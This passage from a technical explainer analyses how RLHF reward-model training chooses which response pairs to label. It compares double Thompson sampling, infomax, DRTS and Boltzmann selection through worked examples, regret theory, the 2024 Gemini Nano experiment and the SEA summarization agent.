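Suppose three responses rank first in 50%, 30% and 20% of draws. The first and second are paired in 51% of comparisons, the first and third in 33%, and the second and third in 16%. The third response therefore appears in almost half of the comparisons, despite ranking first in only 20% of draws. The redraws make the less favored responses appear more often because the favorite can fill only one of the two places.

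The effect is largest when the ensemble is nearly unanimous. If nine of ten members favor one response and the tenth favors another, the formula always pairs these two. In practice, all 30 tries fail about 4% of the time when the favorite is drawn first, so the tenth member's choice appears in roughly 96% of comparisons. This is a good use of labels if the tenth member reflects a real possibility that the data haven't ruled out. If it disagrees only because of its random starting weights, most of the labels go to comparisons with a response that is unlikely to be the best.

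The size of the disagreement between reward functions doesn't affect which pair double Thompson sampling picks. Suppose two candidates are nearly identical, and their scores differ by 0.01 under every reward function, with half of the functions favoring each. If both outscore all the other candidates, double Thompson sampling pairs them every time. The better one would win only 50.25% of the time, so the developer would learn almost nothing from the label about which is better, and would gain almost nothing from knowing.

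When all ensemble members agree on the favorite, its $p_i$ is 1. Every redraw then returns the favorite again, so the fallback pairs it with a random other candidate. If the favorite leads a typical candidate by two points, it wins 88% of the time, so most labels confirm what the model already predicts. If the ensemble is wrong and a single other candidate is better, then with N = 100 the fallback picks that candidate for only about one prompt in 99.

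Agreement among all the members of a ten-member ensemble is also weak evidence, because often none of them ranks first a response that has a small chance of being the best. The rule can therefore stop comparing serious contenders while some doubt remains.

### An example with four responses

To see how the selection rules differ, suppose a prompt has four candidate responses, A to D, and the labels so far leave five reward functions equally likely.

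| Reward function | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | −1 | −3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2 | −1 | −3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 | −1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2 | −1 | −3 |

A and B are both good, but it is unclear which is slightly better. C is poor under every function. D is either fairly good or terrible.

A ranks first under three functions and B under two, so each draw in double Thompson sampling picks A with probability 0.6, B with probability 0.4, and never C or D. The rule compares A with B except when it uses a fallback, which happens about once in eight million prompts.

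Infomax computes the probability that one response beats the other under each reward function and chooses the pair for which this probability varies most. Dwaracherla and colleagues' pseudocode gives the probability as a ratio of raw rewards, which makes no sense for negative rewards, so the calculation here uses the Bradley–Terry formula instead. C beats D with probability 0.88 under functions 1, 3 and 5 and 0.12 under functions 2 and 4, a sample variance of 0.17. For A and B, the probability is either 0.62 or 0.38 and the variance is only 0.02, so infomax compares C with D.

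Melikidze and colleagues proposed double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) and tested it in the experiments where double Thompson sampling did worse than random pairs. DRTS draws a function twice and pairs the best response under one draw with the worst under the other. D ranks last under three functions and C under two, so DRTS pairs A or B with C or D.

| Pair | Double Thompson sampling | DRTS | Variance used by infomax |
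|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100% | 0% | 0.018 |
| A and C | 0% | 24% | 0.0002 |
| A and D | 0% | 36% | 0.020 |
| B and C | 0% | 16% | 0.0002 |
| B and D | 0% | 24% | 0.041 |
| C and D | 0% | 0% | 0.174 |

These DRTS percentages apply when each draw is one of the five whole reward functions. Melikidze and colleagues' pseudocode instead takes lower and upper bounds on each response's reward as input. The bounds don't show which responses' rewards rise and fall together, so draws based on them can rank the responses in ways that no ensemble member does. Liu and colleagues propose pairing the top-ranked response from a single Thompson draw with the response against which its result is most uncertain.

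A label comparing A and B is direct but weak evidence about which response is best, because the two are so close. Before the label, A has a 60% chance of being best. By Bayes's rule, this rises to 71% if A wins and falls to 48% if B wins. A developer who then picks the more likely response is right 62% of the time, compared with 60% without the label.

A label comparing C and D mainly shows whether D is fairly good or terrible. If D wins, the chance that D is fairly good rises from 40% to 83%. Dwaracherla and colleagues object that infomax uses labels on questions like this one, which don't help identify the best response.

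In this example, however, the label on C and D does help, because both functions under which D is fairly good also rank A first. The chance that A is the best rises to 89% if D wins and falls to 39% if C wins. A developer who uses this information picks the best response 73% of the time, compared with 62% with a label on A and B. Infomax therefore chooses the more useful comparison here, even though neither C nor D can be the best response.

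The advantage depends entirely on the link between D's reward and the ranking of A and B. If the two were unrelated, a label on C and D would leave A's chance of being the best at 60%, and the objection to infomax would hold. Five functions are too few to tell whether such a link is real. If D's two high scores were assigned to functions at random, there would be a 30% chance that both went to functions among the three that favor A. Some links are real, for instance when the same feature raises the reward of several responses.

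Training a neural ensemble also adjusts every member's weights to fit the new label and leaves all members equally likely to be drawn, whereas Bayes's rule would make the members that predicted the label more likely to be drawn. If D beats C, training mainly raises D's score relative to C's in the members that predicted the opposite. Their ranking of A and B changes only if the network's features connect the four responses, so much of the benefit calculated above could be lost.

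The labels that DRTS collects are the most predictable of the three, because A or B would beat C or D about 90% of the time. If A beats C, A's chance of being the best rises only from 60% to 61%. If A beats D, that chance falls to 55%, because the functions that favor B are more likely to give D a very low reward. Such labels do little to improve this reward model's choice between A and B, although a clear winner and loser may be useful when the labels train the language model directly.

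### What the regret guarantees cover

Researchers have proved regret bounds for several related algorithms that handle changing prompts. Li and colleagues' algorithm is the closest to double Thompson sampling. It draws two reward functions independently and compares the highest-scoring response under each, but it allows the two responses to be the same. Li and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features and prove that total regret over $T$ prompts is of order $d\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so average regret per prompt halves each time the number of prompts quadruples. They show that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case.

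The proof requires a change to the posterior called feel-good exploration. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced it for numerical rewards, after giving an example in which ordinary Thompson sampling chose optimistic models too rarely. The change raises the probability of drawing reward functions that predict high maximum rewards on past prompts. Li and colleagues' version for comparisons favors functions under which the best available response would have scored far higher than the other response shown.

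Li and colleagues also ran their algorithm without the feel-good term, which brings it closer to the language-model rule. To their surprise, it still performed well in simulations with 32 options, up to 15 features and 2,500 rounds. They left its theoretical analysis to future work.

Even with the feel-good term, the bound is too loose to be informative at the scale of the language-model experiments. If rewards lie between $-B$ and $B$, the bound is $10e^B d\sqrt{T}$ times a logarithmic factor. With B = 2, T = 30,000 labels and d = 128, the width of a hidden layer in Dwaracherla and colleagues' heads, the part before the logarithmic factor is about 1.6 million. Regret under any rule is at most 4 per label, or 120,000 in total, which is already a tighter limit.

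The factor $e^B$ arises because a comparison between very unequal responses is uninformative. The slope of the Bradley–Terry curve is 0.25 when two rewards are equal and about 0.007 when they differ by 5, so the same error in the estimated gap has about 1/38 the effect on the predicted preference. *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes the exponential factor from the part of the bound that dominates over long runs, but its algorithm doesn't use posterior sampling. It picks the best response under the current estimate, then favors an opponent with a high estimated reward and more disagreement among plausible reward functions about the gap between the two responses.

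Li and colleagues' extension to nonlinear rewards assumes that the model can represent the true reward function and that the draws come from the exact modified posterior. Their proof also requires each draw to be independent of the response that the other draw selects. Double Thompson sampling breaks this independence by redrawing until the responses differ, so the theorem would not cover it even with an exact posterior.

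Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, prove a bound of order $\sqrt{T}$ for a broader class of models and for tasks with several steps. Their algorithm makes only one posterior draw per round and compares the resulting policy with the one from the previous round. They assume a known prior, exact posterior draws, and a procedure that always finds the best policy for a given draw. The class of functions must also contain the true function and be complete, meaning closed under the calculation that works backward from later rewards to earlier ones. They note that approximate posterior sampling can perform similarly in practice but has no such guarantee.

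Theory that deals with neural networks directly assumes unrealistically large networks. In *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration*, Oh, Park and Paik (2025) prove a regret bound for algorithms that include a form of Thompson sampling. Their bound requires a network width of order $T^6$, where $T$ is the number of labels, down from $T^{14}$ in earlier work. For 30,000 labels, $T^6$ is about $7 \times 10^{26}$, whereas the heads used by Dwaracherla and colleagues have 128 units per layer.

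The number of ensemble members needed is a separate obstacle, though recent theory has reduced it. For linear problems with numerical rewards, *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* (2026) proves that order $d \log T$ members are enough for regret of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$. In *Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles*, Hwang and Oh (2026) lower the requirement to order $d \log d + d \log\log T$ by refreshing the members' random noise whenever the data have changed enough. With 128 features and 30,000 rounds, these requirements are about 1,300 and 900 members, ignoring constant factors, far fewer than the 930,000 required by Lu and Van Roy's bound in the earlier example with 100 actions.

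Ten members are still too few for either theorem to apply. Hwang and Oh also cite a proof that ensembles with at most $d/2$ members (64 here) can have regret that grows in proportion to $T$ on some problems. The proof concerns worst cases with numerical rewards, so ten members may still choose useful comparisons on real prompts, but no existing theorem guarantees it.

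## The 2024 Gemini Nano experiment, where the rule came first

Dwaracherla and colleagues released the first version of their study in February 2024 and published it that July in the proceedings of ICML, a machine-learning conference. To their knowledge, it was the first study to show a substantial benefit from actively choosing comparisons when tuning large language models. It used Google's first generation of Gemini models, from 2023, so its numbers are out of date.

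### How a run worked

Each run started with a reward model that had not been trained on any labels. The program drew prompts at random from the training split of Anthropic's helpfulness dataset and ran the usual query loop, with 100 candidates per prompt and 32 prompts per batch. At this rate, 40,000 labels take 1,250 batches.

The program kept only the latest 3,200 labels (100 batches) in a buffer and trained on random samples of 32 from it. With ten training steps per batch, it would use each label about ten times on average before discarding it. A discarded label affects the scores only through the weight changes it already caused.

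To build the simulated rater, Dwaracherla and colleagues added a linear layer to Gemini Pro's network and trained both on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. On held-out comparisons, the simulator predicted the recorded human choice 75.5% of the time for helpfulness and 74.8% for harmlessness. It turns its scores into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula and draws each label at random using that probability. The labels therefore follow exactly the formula that the reward models assume. Human raters may depart from it, for instance by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

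For evaluation, the trained reward model picked the best of 100 new candidates for each of the 2,048 held-out prompts. Averaging the simulated rater's probabilities, instead of drawing a label for each comparison, made the win rates less noisy. The reported curves are averages over five random seeds.

Developers more often use the reward model to change the language model's weights. Dwaracherla and colleagues avoided this because it takes far more computation and the results depend on settings whose effects are poorly understood. With best-of-100 selection, a difference between two curves can come only from the reward models and the labels used to train them.

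### Boltzmann selection and the other rules

The experiment compared double Thompson sampling with passive sampling, infomax and Boltzmann selection. Boltzmann selection uses a single reward model, without any estimate of uncertainty, and picks high-scoring responses more often. Its first pick is candidate $n$ with probability

$$q_n = \frac{e^{r(x,y_n)/\tau}}{\sum_{m=1}^{N} e^{r(x,y_m)/\tau}}$$

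where $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature. It draws the second response from the remaining candidates in the same way.

Suppose three candidates have scores of 2, 1.9 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their chances of being picked first are 49%, 44% and 7%. At 0.1, the chances are 73%, 27% and almost zero. At 100, each candidate has about a one-in-three chance. A very low temperature therefore leads to comparing the two highest-scoring responses almost every time, and a very high one amounts to passive sampling.

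Dwaracherla and colleagues tried temperatures up to 1,000 and got the best results from low ones, so the best version of Boltzmann selection nearly always compared the two highest-scoring responses. They also tried a variant that always includes the highest-scoring response and draws only its opponent at random, which did about as well as the standard version after tuning. They report that no other rule they tried with a single reward model did better, so they use Boltzmann selection as their benchmark for what a developer can achieve without uncertainty estimates.

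Infomax and double Thompson sampling both used a ten-member ensemble. For infomax, the program drew 30 members at random, with repeats, and computed the variance of each pair's predicted preference across those draws. The draws include 9.6 of the ten members on average, so the variance is slightly noisier than if the program used every member once.

### The ranking

All three active rules did better than passive sampling, and double Thompson sampling reached the highest win rates. It needed only about 3,000 labels to match passive sampling with 30,000, a tenfold saving.

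Some of this advantage arises because passive sampling rarely compares the best responses with each other. To pick the best of 100 candidates, a reward model has to rank the top few correctly. Two random responses both fall in the top tenth only about 1% of the time, so 30,000 passive labels include about 300 such comparisons. A rule designed to select the best responses makes these comparisons far more often once its reward model is reasonably accurate.

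This doesn't explain the lead over Boltzmann selection, which also concentrates on responses that score well. But Boltzmann selection relies on a single reward model, which can underrate a good response. At a low temperature, Boltzmann selection then leaves that response out, and the mistake persists until labels on other responses happen to correct it. Double Thompson sampling includes the response as soon as one ensemble member ranks it first.

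### Why infomax may have fallen behind

Infomax did very well in the early batches but later fell far short of double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it fell behind because it uses labels on poor responses. That would fit the timing. Early on, the ensemble members' predictions differ on basic matters, such as whether raters prefer an answer to a refusal, and resolving these differences improves the ranking of almost every response. After that, the largest remaining differences may concern responses that nobody would choose.

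However, they offer this only as a possibility and don't report which pairs infomax chose late in a run. The four-response example in the previous section showed that comparing two poor responses can still help identify the best of the four. The same group also used infomax in its 2026 experiment.

Dwaracherla and colleagues seem to have left the exponentials out of their printed formula for infomax, which is the ratio of raw rewards $R_n/(R_n + R_{n'})$. With rewards of 2 and −1, this gives a "probability" of 200%, whereas the Bradley–Terry formula gives 95%. The training loss in the same paper includes the exponentials, and so does the corresponding formula in the 2026 paper by Asghari and colleagues.

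This is probably a printing error, although the conference version repeats it. If the program had used the formula as printed, the variance would have been enormous for any pair whose rewards nearly cancel, such as 1 and −0.99, and infomax would have chosen such pairs however little information they offered. That is unlikely, because infomax started strongly. If the program did contain the error, we could learn very little from the comparison between infomax and double Thompson sampling.

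### What the ensemble contributed

Double Thompson sampling and Boltzmann selection used different reward models as well as different rules for choosing pairs. The average of ten heads often predicts better than one head, so an ensemble could win more comparisons at evaluation even if its labels were no better. Dwaracherla and colleagues provide some evidence against this explanation. For their joint-loss comparison, they trained a single head and an ensemble on 40,000 labels each, and the two predicted single comparisons about equally well.

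They rightly call the ensemble's better joint loss a sanity check, since beating a single head on that measure is an easy test to pass. The result shows that the ensemble's disagreement is informative, but not how accurate the uncertainty estimates have to be for the rule to work. They don't report a more direct test, which would be to collect labels with Boltzmann selection and then train an ensemble on them for the evaluation.

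They did vary the number of ensemble members. Performance improved with more members, but the gains became marginal at around ten, so they used ten in the main experiment. This is good news for developers, because the regret theorems discussed earlier would require hundreds or thousands. With ten members, the draws can pick at most ten of the 100 candidates, which leaves at most 45 of the 4,950 possible pairs, and those were apparently enough.

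The plateau may not hold for other kinds of ensemble. If the members differed in more than their heads, having more than ten might still add useful disagreement.

### Tuning with free labels

Dwaracherla and colleagues tuned each rule separately. Besides the three output scales for the ensembles, they tried five strengths for the weight penalty and 1, 10 or 100 training steps per batch. Infomax improved with more training steps, while the other rules eventually got worse because their reward models overfitted.

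Tuning each rule separately is fair in that it shows each at its best. But it also means infomax and double Thompson sampling may have used ensembles that initially disagreed by different amounts, so the rule for choosing pairs may not be the only difference between them.

A developer who pays for labels would find this tuning expensive. Changing the ensemble's settings changes which pairs double Thompson sampling selects, so testing a setting properly requires new labels. If each test takes 3,000 labels, trying three output scales takes 9,000, and the saving over passive sampling falls from 27,000 labels to 21,000. Testing all 45 combinations of output scale, penalty strength and training steps would take 135,000 labels, more than four times as many as passive sampling needs.

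Passive sampling avoids this problem because it picks pairs without consulting the reward model, so the same labels can be reused to test every setting. The tenfold saving therefore assumes that the developer already knows good settings, perhaps from a simulation like this one. The learning rate may be easier to choose, because the value that Dwaracherla and colleagues selected by joint loss also worked best when the rules chose their own comparisons.

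### One prompt in detail

To illustrate how uncertainty helps, Dwaracherla and colleagues followed the predictions for one held-out prompt. They compared the response that the double Thompson sampling run eventually chose with the one that the Boltzmann run chose. The simulated rater prefers the double Thompson sampling response 57.5% of the time.

At some points during training, the ensemble's average prediction wrongly gave the first response less than a 50% chance of winning. But the upper end of the confidence interval, two standard deviations above that average, stayed above 50%, so the interval still included the possibility that the first response was better. After 40,000 labels, the ensemble correctly predicted that the first response was more likely to win, while the single reward model used with Boltzmann selection still predicted the second.

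The prompt came from the evaluation set, so neither run had collected any labels on it. The correction must have come from labels on other prompts, and the ensemble's uncertainty about these two responses can't have led the rule to compare them. Probably the ensemble was uncertain about some feature of the two responses, and the rule collected labels on other responses that shared it.

The stakes were also small, since a preference of 57.5% corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.3 and choosing the wrong response on this prompt would barely change the average win rate. The example shows how a correction can happen, but a single prompt can't show how often it does, or whether Boltzmann selection corrects its own mistakes on other prompts.

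### How far the tenfold saving can be trusted

The buffer may have exaggerated the advantage of double Thompson sampling, which reached the target win rate with about 3,000 labels, all of which still fit in the buffer. Passive sampling needed 30,000 labels to reach the same rate, and the program had discarded 26,800 of them by then. The discarded labels had already shaped the weights, but a reward model trained on all 30,000 at once might have done better. Dwaracherla and colleagues don't report results with a larger buffer, so it is unclear how much of the saving in labels would remain.

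Asghari and colleagues, whose team includes three of the four researchers behind the 2024 experiment, later discussed that experiment among earlier studies of active exploration. They put the gains in those studies at twofold to fivefold, but don't explain why this is lower than the tenfold figure from 2024. They also note that the earlier studies covered a much narrower range of prompts than their own.

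All of the 2024 curves flatten, too. Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute this to the reward model's limited capacity, roughly how much it can learn from feedback, and expect larger reward models to keep improving for longer. But they saw no substantial improvement when they widened the single head from 128 units per layer to as many as 2,048, which suggests that the head's size wasn't the main limit. The frozen embedding is a more likely bottleneck, and the small buffer may also contribute.

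Best-of-100 selection also limits the win rate. If Gemini Nano writes an excellent answer to some prompt once in a thousand attempts, 100 candidates will include one only about 10% of the time. The candidates also don't improve during a run. In ordinary RLHF, labels improve the language model, so later comparisons can be between better responses. The experiment can't show whether double Thompson sampling would keep its lead if the language model improved during the run.

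The evaluation may also favor double Thompson sampling, because it depends on identifying the best of 100 responses from Nano, and the rule uses its labels for that purpose. A developer who wants a reward model that scores poor responses accurately, for example to filter out harmful ones, might do better with a rule that compares a wider range of responses.

### The forecast of much larger savings

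Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that the saving could reach several orders of magnitude as feedback grows to billions of interactions. They imagine a language model that generates millions or billions of ideas, one of them ingenious, and raters whose feedback helps find it. They write that efficient exploration could bring superhuman creativity decades sooner.

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* infers from the shape of the curves in one plot that the percentage of labels saved by double Thompson sampling grows with scale. The horizontal axis shows how many labels double Thompson sampling needs to reach a given win rate, and the vertical axis shows how many another rule needs. The paper describes the curves as concave but acknowledges that the plots are not conclusive.

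On these axes, a concave curve would imply the opposite. Suppose double Thompson sampling reaches one win rate with 1,000 labels and a higher one with 3,000, while passive sampling needs 4,000 labels to reach the lower win rate. If passive sampling needs 10,000 labels to reach the higher win rate, the curve is concave and the saving falls from 75% to 70%. If it needs 30,000, the curve is convex and the saving rises to 90%. The curve would be concave if the axes were swapped, so "concave" may be a slip in the description.

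Even if the saving grew during the experiment, it might not keep growing at larger scales. A flattening baseline inflates the calculated saving even when the two win rates differ by only a few points. Since all the win-rate curves appear to level off, the curve in the plot could bend upward for this reason alone, even if billions of labels brought no benefit. To test the forecast, researchers would have to repeat the comparison with larger reward models and much more data, and check whether the saving still grows at win rates that both rules can reach.

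## SEA, where the language model learns during collection

SEA (Sample-Efficient Alignment) is an agent that Liu and colleagues released in November 2024 and presented at a NeurIPS workshop that year. It updates the language model after every batch, so later candidates come from a better model, whereas Dwaracherla and colleagues kept Gemini Nano fixed during collection. Each label in SEA trains both the reward model that picks the pairs and the language model that writes the responses.

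### One draw or two

SEA always picks the first response with a Thompson draw from its ensemble. How it picks the second depends on who compares the responses. If they are users, SEA draws again, as in double Thompson sampling. If they are paid raters, it looks for the opponent whose result against the first response is most uncertain:

$$y' = \arg\max_{b}\ \operatorname{Var}_k\big[\sigma(r_k(x,y) - r_k(x,b))\big]$$

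Here $y$ is the first response, $b$ runs over the candidates, and the variance is taken across the ensemble members $k$.

Double Thompson sampling would pair two nearly identical favorites, but SEA avoids this with the second rule. Every member predicts a preference close to 50% for such a pair, so the variance is close to zero and SEA chooses another opponent. It also avoids opponents that are almost certain to lose, because the variance is low for them too. If the members' score gaps range from 5 to 9, their predicted preferences range only from 99.3% to 99.99%.

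High variance doesn't guarantee a useful label, though. In the earlier example with responses A to D, the first response is A or B, and the opponent is always D. Whichever response wins, A remains most likely to be the best, so a developer would still pick A and be right 60% of the time, the same as without the label. A label on A and B would raise this to 62%.

Liu and colleagues use a separate rule for paid raters because Thompson sampling can be slow to identify the best option. It may keep trying an option that is almost certainly good and neglect others that could be better. They cite a 2016 result by Daniel Russo about ordinary Thompson sampling, which tries one option per round. Russo's remedy was to redraw until a different option comes first. Double Thompson sampling already does this to choose its second response, so the objection applies to it less strongly.

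### How SEA learns

For each prompt, the current language model writes 20 candidates, and an ensemble of 20 heads scores them. The heads sit on a frozen transformer with 0.4 billion parameters, and each has two hidden layers of 128 units, as in the Gemini Nano experiment. SEA handles prompts in batches of 128. After each batch, it trains the ensemble on five random batches of past labels and trains the language model on the newest batch.

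Some of the labels that train the language model are artificial. The rater provides every label for the first 1,000 samples. After that, about 30% come from the ensemble, with a randomly drawn member choosing the winner. From then on, the language model trains on about 43% more pairs than the rater labels. The ensemble learns only from the rater's labels.

The artificial labels provide extra training and are also meant to keep the candidates varied. Suppose one ensemble member gives higher scores to summaries that quote the original post, and the others don't. If the language model learned only from the rater's labels, it might stop writing such summaries before the members agreed on whether they were better. When Thompson sampling then drew that member, there would be no such summary among the candidates to choose. Training on labels from individual members encourages the language model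 to keep proposing responses that each member scores highly.

Unlike the earlier designs, this ensemble keeps its anchor at a constant strength of 0.5, while the average loss on the labels doesn't grow as more arrive. By the Bayesian reasoning given earlier, the anchor's share of the loss should shrink as labels accumulate, so the heads may disagree too much late in a run, making the uncertainty estimates too high. The printed loss also subtracts the anchor penalty, which would push the heads away from their starting weights. This is probably a misprint, because the accompanying text describes a pull toward them.

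### The summarization experiment

Liu and colleagues tested SEA on summarizing Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. They used 50,000 prompts and allowed up to 50,000 labels. The language models were Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters that had already been trained to summarize. They ran each experiment with three random seeds.

The simulated rater was Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model far larger than SEA's own. It always preferred the response it scored higher, however small the difference, so its answer for a given pair never varied, unlike that of the rater in the Gemini Nano experiment. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such a rater doesn't capture the randomness of human choices.

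The SEA experiments used three losses to train the language models: DPO, IPO and SLiC. DPO keeps pushing the preferred and rejected responses apart, but with less force as the gap widens. IPO sets a target gap and penalizes the model for exceeding it. SLiC pushes with constant force until the gap is wide enough, then stops.

The main baseline was passive online learning, which also updates the language model after every batch but chooses pairs by passive sampling. It is a fairer baseline than the second one, an offline version trained on a fixed dataset, because both SEA and passive online learning benefit from an improving language model.

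Liu and colleagues also tested two earlier methods with DPO for exploring while the language model learns, neither of which uses a separate reward model. Active preference learning (APL) selects pairs using the rewards implied by the language model's probabilities. Exploratory preference optimization (XPO) adds a term to the DPO loss that favors responses that haven't been sampled yet.

### The saving in labels

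SEA reached a higher win rate than passive online learning at all three model sizes and with all three losses. With DPO, it reached the same win rates with a fifth to a half as many labels. Passive online learning also did better than offline training, so part of SEA's gain over offline training came from updating the language model during collection rather than from selecting pairs.

SEA needs fewer labels than passive learning, but it generates about ten times as much text per comparison, because it generates 20 responses for each one and passive learning generates two.

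APL clearly beat passive online learning with the smallest model, but its advantage shrank as model size increased and had almost vanished at 6.9 billion parameters. XPO ended slightly ahead of passive learning with the smallest model and fell behind it with the larger ones. Liu and colleagues ran APL and XPO with the settings recommended in the original papers but chose SEA's anchor strength by a coarse search, so the comparison may favor SEA somewhat.

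At 1 billion parameters, SEA also gained much more with DPO than with IPO or SLiC, although offline training reached win rates of about 70% with all three. The benefit of choosing pairs therefore depends partly on how the language model learns from them.

### Separating selection from artificial labels

SEA differs from passive online learning in how it chooses pairs and in its use of artificial labels. To separate the effects of these two differences, Liu and colleagues trained seven variants of the smallest model with DPO.

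| Variant | Choice of pairs | Artificial labels | What answers test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Passive | No | Updated language model |
| 2 | Active | No | Updated language model |
| 3 (SEA) | Active | Yes | Updated language model |
| 4 | Passive | No | Best of N from the updated model |
| 5 | Active | No | Best of N from the updated model |
| 6 | Active | Yes | Best of N from the updated model |
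| 7 | Active | No | Best of N from the starting model |

Variant 2 did better than variant 1, so choosing the pairs helped even without artificial labels. Variant 3 did better still. The order was the same with best-of-N selection, where variant 6 beat variant 5 and variant 5 beat variant 4. Comparing variants 4 and 5 is especially useful because both train a reward model and use it to pick the final response, so they differ only in which pairs the rater compared.

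The gain from artificial labels is harder to interpret because they have two effects that the ablation doesn't separate. They give the language model more training for the same number of real labels, and they change which candidates it writes.

Like the Gemini Nano setup, variant 7 trains only the reward model and picks from the responses of a fixed language model. It stopped improving once the reward model had converged. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the language model being fixed, which may also have limited the Gemini Nano results.

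The resemblance is only partial. Variant 7 used a much smaller candidate set, and Liu and colleagues describe its selection only as active, so it may not have used double Thompson sampling. It is a better test of the effect of a fixed language model than of the earlier selection rule.

### Three rules compared

Liu and colleagues then compared three selection rules directly, again at 1 billion parameters. Two were SEA's own. The third, Uncertainty, searches all pairs for the one whose score gap varies most across the ensemble, regardless of how good the responses are.

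The SEA paper measured performance in two ways. The first, for when users provide the labels, was the average win rate of the responses shown to the rater during collection. The second, for paid labels, was the win rate of the latest language model on held-out prompts.

| Rule | Responses during collection | Final language model |
|---|---|---|
| Two Thompson draws | Best | Third |
| One draw plus variance | Second | Best |
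| Largest variance in score gap | Third | Second |

The results fit the distinction between users and paid raters. Double Thompson sampling shows two responses that each might be the best, so the people comparing them see good responses throughout collection. One draw plus variance shows somewhat worse responses but produces a better final language model. Its lead over Uncertainty suggests that keeping at least one promising response in each pair helps.

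Double Thompson sampling came last in this comparison, but passive sampling wasn't included, so the result doesn't show that double Thompson sampling is worse than passive sampling. The comparison also covered only one task and one model size, and the rater's labels contained no randomness.

Uncertainty also differs from the infomax rule in the Gemini Nano experiment, because it uses the variance of the score gap, while infomax uses the variance of the predicted preference. A gap that varies between 6 and 10 has the same variance as one that varies between −2 and 2, but only the second leaves real doubt about the winner. In the four-response example, Uncertainty would compare B with D, while infomax compares C with D. Uncertainty's second place here therefore doesn't directly contradict infomax's weaker result in 2024.

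The number of prompts equaled the label budget, so the agent had little use for knowing the best response to a prompt it had already seen. Each label mattered for how much it improved the language model on other prompts. Double Thompson sampling therefore had little to gain from one helpful trait of the rater, which would always pick the better of A and B in the four-response example, so that one label would settle which is best.

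### Do similar responses give small gradients?

Liu and colleagues offer two reasons for the poor final result of double Thompson sampling. First, it explores less because it always chooses two responses that seem good. Second, two responses of similar quality produce smaller gradients, so training changes the language model's weights less. They don't report gradient sizes, so the second reason remains a hypothesis.

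The DPO formula shows what would have to be true for it to hold. If $u$ is the reward gap between the winner and the loser implied by the language model's probabilities, the size of the gradient from one label is

$$\beta\,\sigma(-u)\,\big\lVert \nabla \ln \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla \ln \pi(y^- \mid x) \big\rVert$$

where $y^+$ is the winner, $y^-$ is the loser, and $\beta$ is a constant (0.1 in these experiments). As in reward-model training, the factor $\sigma(-u)$ shrinks as the model comes to favor the winner.

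This factor is 0.5 for every pair at the start of training, when the implied gap is always zero. In a well-trained model, the gap is near zero for two equally good responses and wide for an unequal pair, so the factor is larger for the equally good pair.

The last part of the formula measures how differently the two responses' probabilities depend on the model's weights, so it can make the gradient small. If two summaries share nearly all their words, raising the probability of one also raises the other's, and most of the gradient cancels. This could easily happen with short summaries of the same post. The explanation then depends on good responses having similar wording, which developers could check.

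Gradients from different labels can also cancel out. If a rater prefers the first response with probability $p$, the average gradient from a pair is proportional to $p - \sigma(u)$, where $u$ is now the implied gap between the first response and the second. When the implied gap is zero, $p - \sigma(u)$ is 0.4 if the first response wins 90% of the time and zero if it wins half the time. Skywork always preferred the same response in a given pair, so cancellation between labels on the same pair can't explain the main result. But labels on similar pairs from different prompts could still produce opposing gradients.

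Theoretical work on DPO partly supports the hypothesis. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) recommends pairs in which one response has both a much higher reward and a much higher probability under the current model than the other. It recommends them because they give a smaller upper bound on the error during training, which suggests faster learning but doesn't prove it.

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, instead ask how much a set of comparisons reveals about the best policy. They prove that the choice of pairs affects the final DPO policy through an information matrix, which measures how precisely the labels let one estimate the relevant parameters. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label's information is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the first response is preferred. This is 0.25 for an even pair and about 0.05 for a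 pair that splits 95 to 5, so the even pair carries about five times as much information if both pairs differ equally in their features. Even pairs lose this advantage when the two responses are nearly the same, because their features hardly differ. The analysis covers pairs chosen in a single round before any feedback, so it doesn't apply directly to SEA.

The comparisons also need to include good responses, even when the gap between two poor ones is large. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that the DPO loss gives no direct signal to make a good response more likely if that response never appears in the comparisons. This fits how the three rules ranked by the quality of the final model, since one draw plus variance always includes a response that at least one ensemble member ranks first, while Uncertainty may compare two responses that no member ranks first.

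### A less predictable rater

To test SEA with less predictable feedback, Liu and colleagues replaced Skywork with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, as the judge of the summaries. The learning curves became noisier, but SEA still learned from the fewest labels and reached the highest final win rate.

Changing the rater reversed the ranking of the two earlier exploration methods, APL and XPO. APL learned quickly at first but ended below passive online learning, while XPO was unstable at first but finished above it. The test compared whole agents, so it doesn't show whether changing the rater would also change the order of SEA's three selection rules.

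### Later tests

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) retested APL with newer models, including Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen2.5-7B. APL gave little or no gain in win rate over random pairs, even when models from OpenAI's GPT-5 family supplied the labels. Each cycle of selection and training also took about 20 times as long. The result extends Liu and colleagues' finding that APL's advantage faded as the model grew.

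The version of APL in that study picks the prompts on which the language model is least certain, then the pairs with the largest implied reward gaps. Its failure suggests that a large estimated gap alone doesn't make a label useful. But APL's estimates come from the language model being trained, with no ensemble to measure their uncertainty, so the result is only weak evidence about SEA's rules.

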